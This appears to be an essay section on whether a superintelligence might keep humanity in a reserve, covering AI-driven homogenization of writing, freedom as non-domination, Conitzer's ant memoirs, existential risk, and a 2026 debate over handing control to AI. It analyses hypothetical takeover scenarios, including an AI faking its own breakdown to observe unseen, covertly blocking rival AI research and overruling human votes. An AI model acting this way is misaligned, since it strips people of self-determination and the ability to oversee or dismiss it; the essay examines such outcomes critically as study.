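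The closest experiment to this question tests how chatbots treat individual users. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues built HumanAgencyBench in 2025 to measure whether chatbots leave important decisions to users, encourage learning and avoid manipulating users' values. They found that chatbots gave low to moderate support for users' control over their own lives, with large differences between developers.

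Researchers could easily adapt the forced-choice method. They could ask a model to choose between a world in which a thousand small languages have living speakers and one in which nobody speaks them but perfect recordings exist. They could also ask it to choose between giving people slightly better health and giving them the power to make their own laws. Consistent answers would at least show whether the model distinguishes between keeping people and keeping information about them.

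### Writing with AI suggestions

Everyday use of AI models may be making human culture less varied. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them by pressing a key.

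Agarwal and colleagues used software to measure how similar the essays were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average similarity between an Indian essay and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays also became more alike within each country. AI moved Indian writing towards ordinary American writing more than the reverse.

The researchers also trained a program to tell which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6 per cent of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 83.5 per cent when they wrote with them. For the emails, which contained few obvious clues such as the names of dishes, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. That is little better than always guessing "India", which would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

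The AI's suggestions also changed the content of the essays. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those who wrote with AI tended to mention family gatherings, gifts and happiness, which would suit almost any festival. The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi. Sushi appeared in three essays by the 36 Indians who had suggestions, but none of the 24 who wrote without AI chose it as their favourite food.

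These are small numbers, and Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about whether the suggestions changed anyone's preferences. The similarity results are also less certain than they look. The researchers compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic, which gave 2,784 comparisons without AI. But these came from only 53 people, and comparisons that share a writer are not independent evidence. The change in how well the program identified writers makes the overall finding more convincing, although that result comes from the same essays.

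Other experiments have found a similar loss of variety. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from an AI. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas better on average, but those stories were also more like one another. Using several AIs may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were versions of two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver.

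Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o made Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something clearly Indian, but otherwise defaulted to Western ones. An AI can therefore hold a lot of information about a culture while reducing the flow of new material from its people. Nobody designed these writing tools to conserve cultures, and a developer could make one that offered local suggestions first.

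### Applying the results to a superintelligence

None of these experiments can establish what a superintelligence would want. They tested systems that people could retrain or switch off, and none of those systems had to choose between keeping humanity and using the Earth for something else. A model's answers to a questionnaire also can't show whether it cares about human cultures or has only learned that people approve of caring about them.

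Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more similar as the models get larger. They suspect this happens because the models learned from much the same text. If so, the trend might not help forecast the preferences of an AI that learned mainly by experimenting on the world, as Schmidhuber's curious agents do.

The simulation failures are an even weaker guide, because they depend on what present models can do. Centaur had trouble with slot machines in 2025, but a superintelligence with better data might not. The noisy TV problem doesn't depend on ability in this way, since greater intelligence doesn't make a random picture predictable. A superintelligence whose only goal was surprise would still choose noise over people. These experiments can't show whether anyone would build one with that goal.

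## Whether preserved people could govern themselves and make progress

People in a living reserve might choose their own careers and elect their own leaders but have no say in whether humanity left the Earth. Their freedom would depend on which decisions the AI left to them.

Self-determination has three levels. The first is personal choice, such as whom to marry, what work to do and which god, if any, to worship. The second is collective self-government, a community's power to make its own laws and to choose and dismiss its leaders. The third is control over humanity's long-term future, including whether to settle other planets, redesign human biology or build minds greater than our own.

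Scientific progress adds to what people know, material progress makes them healthier and richer, and moral progress improves how they treat one another, as the abolition of slavery did. An AI could supply one kind of progress without the others, for instance by curing every disease in a reserve without explaining how.

The table compares three ways an AI might study living people. As an unseen observer, the AI watches without making contact. In a managed reserve, it is open about its presence, looks after people and enforces some rules. In an experimental colony, it changes how people live to see what happens.

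| | Unseen observer | Managed reserve | Experimental colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal choice | As much as local laws and customs allow | Wide, within the AI's rules | Only where it doesn't affect the experiment |
| Collective self-government | People make their own laws | Probably limited to local matters | The AI may impose a form of government |
| Control over the long-term future | None, though people may think they have it | None, and people know it | None |
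| Scientific progress | Possible, short of a rival AI | Fast if the AI teaches, with the same limit | Depends on the experiment |
| Material progress | People have to achieve it themselves | The AI can provide it | Some groups get it and others don't |
| Moral progress | Possible | Possible, unless the AI protects old customs | Possible, but the AI may reverse it |

In every case in the table, people would not control humanity's long-term future, because the AI could overrule any decision it disliked. Their everyday freedom varies much more from case to case.

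### Reasons to leave people alone

A researcher who wants to know how people naturally behave has to let them do so. If an AI fixed every price in a market, it would learn nothing about how people bargain. People also behave differently when they know someone is watching, so the best data might come from people who didn't know. An AI that reasoned like this would let people run their own affairs.

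In 1973 the radio astronomer John Ball proposed that aliens might be treating the Earth in this way. He offered his "zoo hypothesis" to explain why nobody has found any sign of them. He argued that advanced civilisations may be common, and that the most advanced could control whether less advanced species noticed them. They might have set the Earth aside as a wilderness area or a zoo. In a perfect zoo, the animals would never meet their keepers or know that they had any. Ball admitted that he found the idea unpleasant and would rather have believed that aliens wanted to talk.

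If the zoo hypothesis were right, everything humanity has achieved, from farming to democracy, would have happened inside a reserve. But the only evidence for it is that we see no aliens, which we would also expect if there were none. Every civilisation within reach would also have to respect the zoo, since one that broke the rules would give the others away. A lone superintelligence wouldn't need anyone else's cooperation, but people would know that they had built it. To become an unseen observer, it would have to convince them that it had broken down or gone away, or raise a generation with no record of it.

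Musk expects a curious AI to want humanity to do more than survive. He said on Cheeky Pint that eliminating humanity would be much less interesting than seeing it "grow and prosper". An AI that wants to find out how humanity will develop would defeat that purpose by controlling the outcome, so it would have a reason to let people invent things, found new states and change their minds about right and wrong. This is the best argument for expecting preserved people to be free, but it applies only to an AI that wants to watch events unfold.

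People can still make progress of their own after contact with a more capable AI. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of millions of moves by professional Go players since 1950. The quality of the players' decisions had hardly changed for decades, but it improved markedly after an AI beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017. The players also tried more new moves. However, they had chosen to learn from the AI, and it did not limit how they used what they learned.

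### Limits on AI research and expansion

Even an AI that highly valued natural behaviour would probably stop people from building a rival. In Tegmark's "gatekeeper" outcome, a superintelligence interferes only as much as necessary to prevent another superintelligence. According to Conn, this future has plenty of robots slightly less intelligent than humans, and some people have merged with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

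How much science people lost would depend on what the AI prohibited. It could allow all research and intervene only when someone began to assemble a dangerous machine. That would require constant surveillance, but it would leave most of physics, medicine and mathematics unrestricted. A more cautious AI might ban fast computers, which would hold back weather forecasting, drug design and much of engineering. If the AI wanted to remain unseen, it would also have to hide the ban. If every large computing project failed, each for a different reason, engineers would eventually suspect that something was stopping them, and their behaviour would no longer be natural.

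The AI might restrict space travel for the same reason, because settlers around another star could build a rival out of its sight. Light from the nearest other star takes more than four years to reach us, so an AI on Earth would learn about the rival years too late. It could send guards with the settlers, but it might also want the other stars for itself. Patel described to Musk a future in which robots of a million varieties had their own star systems and humans stayed on Earth.

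### Conflicts between research and people's wishes

An AI might want to keep cultures as they are, while the people in them want to change. Suppose it values all 7,000 living languages, and the teenagers in a mountain village want to move to the city and speak the national language. If they go, the village's language may disappear within two generations. The AI could fence the village in, or make it so prosperous that the teenagers preferred to stay. The second method is much gentler, but the AI would still be steering their lives to suit its collection. An AI that instead wanted to know how languages die would have no reason to keep the teenagers at home.

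Keeping cultures as they are could also prevent moral progress. In 1900 women could vote in national elections only in New Zealand. An AI conserving that year's political customs would have had to stop women elsewhere from winning the vote.

An AI that observed people in secret would leave them free to change, but it would withhold help to keep its data natural, much as no-contact policies leave isolated peoples without antibiotics. In the twentieth century alone, such an observer would have let smallpox kill about 300 million people.

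Human researchers have withheld treatment for this kind of reason. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began studying 399 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, along with 201 men who didn't have it. Its doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". Penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, but the doctors kept it from the men to follow the disease to its end. The study stopped only in 1972, after a whistleblower went to the press.

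Experiments on whole societies would restrict people further. To test a new form of government, an AI might introduce it in 20 towns and leave 20 similar towns unchanged. People in the unchanged towns might hear about the new system and vote to adopt it, or move to a town that had it, which would spoil the comparison. To prevent this, the AI would have to block news and travel between the towns and overrule any vote to adopt the system.

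### Whether an unused power matters

An AI that never interfered, and gave people medicine when they asked, would avoid most of these harms. Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, would still call the people under it unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, without having to consider the other's interests and opinions. His usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave can live that way only because the master permits it.

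Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, disagrees. He imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to rule everyone around him, but dislikes the idea and lives alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant doesn't make his neighbours unfree, because their freedom depends on how likely anyone is to interfere with them, and the giant almost certainly won't. By the same reasoning, an unseen observer with no wish to interfere wouldn't make people unfree either.

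Pettit replies that if only the likelihood of interference mattered, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. Flattery might get him fewer orders, but he would still depend just as much on his master's mood. People in a known reserve would be in the same kind of position if their survival depended on being interesting. Musk expressed a similar worry when he told Cheeky Pint that the universe may be a simulation whose makers will end it if it becomes boring, so it is important to keep them interested. People who lived by that rule would marry, quarrel and vote partly to entertain their observers, which would make them poor subjects for a study of natural behaviour.

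People who didn't know about the AI would have no reason to flatter it. But a power that an AI has never used is one that it may still use later. Suppose it has a constant chance p of finding a reason to interfere in any given year. The chance that it interferes at least once in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the yearly chance p is 1 in 1,000, the cumulative chance is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Unlike Kramer's giant, an AI need not grow old and die, so Kramer's argument would apply to it only if p stayed extremely close to zero. The people in the reserve could not check p or reduce it.

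### Conitzer's ants

Even an AI that wanted people to direct their own future might not be able to let them. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, explores this problem through seven fictional memoirs in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* In the memoirs, ants have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans try to do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is good for ants.

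| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing predators | Disease destroys colonies and the humans don't know why |
| 2 | Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to spear them |
| 3 | Study the world in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, and the colonies still collapse |
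| 4 | Study and give advice, but never act | They can't explain infectious disease to an ant |
| 5 | Act on their theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use a fungicide |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the anthill and other sacred things unchanged | They guard the ants against meteorites, but the ants never leave Earth |
| 7 | Whatever the ants would want if they understood everything humans do | A council argues about what that is, and sends some ants into space at nearly the speed of light |

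The humans can't do much for the ants if they stick to what the ants understand, but going further means deciding on the ants' behalf. In the sixth memoir, which most resembles a reserve, the ants are safe for billions of years. Conitzer wonders whether they might have liked to spread to other planets, even if that meant living in slightly different anthills. The seventh memoir allows for this, but the council has to guess what ants would want if they were no longer much like ants. If it gave up guessing and maximised their pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own theory of what is good for ants.

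Even with fair elections, people in a reserve could vote only on options they could describe. They would still be better off than the ants, because they have language and a superintelligence might be an extremely good teacher. A patient can choose sensibly between two operations without being able to perform either. Conitzer doubts that enough effort would let people follow a superintelligence's reasoning, noting that they still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century of it. He also assumes that nobody enhances human brains, which might let people catch up.

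Conitzer writes about AIs that follow human instructions, and he sets aside whether anyone could build one. A research AI would have no obligation to follow such instructions. It might have less trouble with the problem than the council does, since it could study people without working out what they would want.

### Comfortable confinement as an existential catastrophe

Some philosophers would class life in a reserve with human extinction, even if the people there could be healthy and content for a billion years. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions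 depend on what humanity could have become, so they can include a future in which nobody suffers.

Bostrom's estimates indicate the size of the loss. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life between them. He thought the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. A permanent reserve of a billion people would therefore contain at most one part in 10¹⁶ of that potential. If the AI released everyone after a thousand years, they would have lost very little of it, so the verdict applies only if the confinement is permanent.

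Bostrom's definition might not cover every permanent reserve, because the AI is also intelligent life that originated on Earth. If it built a worthwhile civilisation of its own, Earth-originating life might fulfil its potential without humans. Musk seems to lean this way. He told Cheeky Pint that it would be good for intelligence to continue, ideally with human intelligence included.

Others reject judging a future by what it might have contained. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we have reasons to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. On that view, nobody is harmed if trillions of possible people never exist, and the reserve is only as bad as the lives of those inside it. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that definitions of existential risk based on lost potential depend on a contested ideal of technological expansion that most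 people have never endorsed. If these objections are right, a comfortable reserve would be much less bad than extinction, though anyone who wanted to leave would still be imprisoned.

### The dispute over handing over control

In late 2026, people who build AI argued in public about whether humanity should deliberately give up control to AI, an idea critics call "handoverism". In this case, the AI would care about human welfare, and at least some people would have chosen the handover. But if the handover were permanent, people would lose control over their long-term future, as they would in a reserve.

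Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports the case for giving AI control. Once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Similarly, the argument goes, once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational and perhaps unethical. The argument is persuasive when everyone agrees on the aim, such as reducing the 1.2 million road deaths each year. But governments often have to choose between aims. A lower speed limit saves lives but makes journeys longer, and accident statistics can't determine how much delay is worth accepting to save a life.

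Mills, citing unnamed sources, wrote that some employees of the AI company Anthropic had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A spokesperson for Anthropic answered that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often called for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

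Scott Alexander has defended a more complete handover. In an essay quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), he writes that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction, and he asks why they shouldn't just tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent, and asks when most of humanity would have consented to this. A developer at one of the big AI companies told her that he didn't want humanity to lose power permanently, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and thought losing power was much better than everyone dying.

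The columnist Ezra Klein asked Americans to imagine a button that would make China the leading power, so far ahead that they could barely understand what it was doing. Pressing it would give them new medicines, cheap energy and long lives of luxury, but they could never take back control. Klein thinks many people in technology are offering the same deal with AI in China's place.

People might also lose control without ever deciding to. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* is an essay by Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, who says it gives only his own views. Ball imagines a company whose AIs do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people. If human managers only slow it down, competition gives the owners a strong incentive to give up control. If this happened throughout the economy, markets might serve machines more than people. Ball first made the argument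 in a lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that he called for humans to stay in charge and proposed tighter limits on powerful systems, possibly including nationalisation. The magazine objected that a few companies could end up with a monopoly.

Several executives rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei replied to the report about Anthropic the day it appeared. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports Amodei's view that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. In the full statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have long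 claimed that it makes better decisions than democracy. He distinguished government by AI from using AI to drive cars or design drugs, which he often favours. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

Not all of Amodei's critics were persuaded. Mowshowitz found the statement consistent with what Amodei had said before. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argued that Amodei's earlier writing supported the opposite reading, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been more explicit. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raised the more basic objection that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such an AI at all, which nobody had voted on.

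Mowshowitz argues that every alternative to a handover he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, to use aligned AIs to monitor others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak himself expects people to lose control quickly if AI continues on its present path.

Pettit's account of domination suggests which kinds of delegation are safe. He describes someone who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. The friend can refuse the owner a drink tonight but does not dominate him, because the owner can get the key back the next day by asking. An AI that ran hospitals, or even drafted laws, could be like the friend as long as people could dismiss it. After a permanent handover, it would be more like the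 kind master, and people born later would live under it without ever having had a vote.

### What people say they want

No large survey appears to have asked people about the preservation scenario. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's online vote on Tegmark's outcomes. Conn's summary included an invitation to vote but no results. Anyone could vote, so a tally would represent only people interested enough in AI to find the website. Voters also read descriptions of how people would feel in each outcome, so someone who rejected the zookeeper outcome might have been objecting to the captives' misery rather than their captivity.

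In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment that separates how a life feels from what it is really like. An "experience machine" would give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing everything was real. Nozick expected people to refuse. In a study Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84 per cent of students refused when asked a version of the question.

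People answer differently when asked to imagine that they are already in the machine. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked small groups of undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in one and could now leave. When the scenario said nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. Of those told they were really prisoners, 87 per cent chose to stay, as did 50 per cent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists. Many people seem to dislike giving up the life they know, whether or not it is real. By the same reasoning, people who would refuse to enter a reserve might also refuse to leave one if they had been born there. The comparison is loose, because people in a reserve would have real friends and work, and would be mistaken only about who was in charge.

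Polls on superintelligence have mainly asked whether anyone should build it. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. About 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute also reported that three-quarters wanted strong regulation, more like the oversight of medicines than industry self-regulation. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

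Both organisations campaign for restrictions on superintelligence, which may have influenced the wording. The 64 per cent also includes both people who would accept a superintelligence if it were proven to be under control and people who would never accept one. The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign, surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. About 60 per cent said that AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, but about two-thirds accepted at least a small role for it in developing new medicines. Amodei later drew a similar distinction between governing and doing particular tasks. None of these polls offered people wealth, health and safety in exchange for control, so we can't tell from them how many would take Klein's deal.

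People who work on AI may be more willing to accept a handover. According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports one, and that support is higher inside the AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote her essay, and her figure does not come from a poll.
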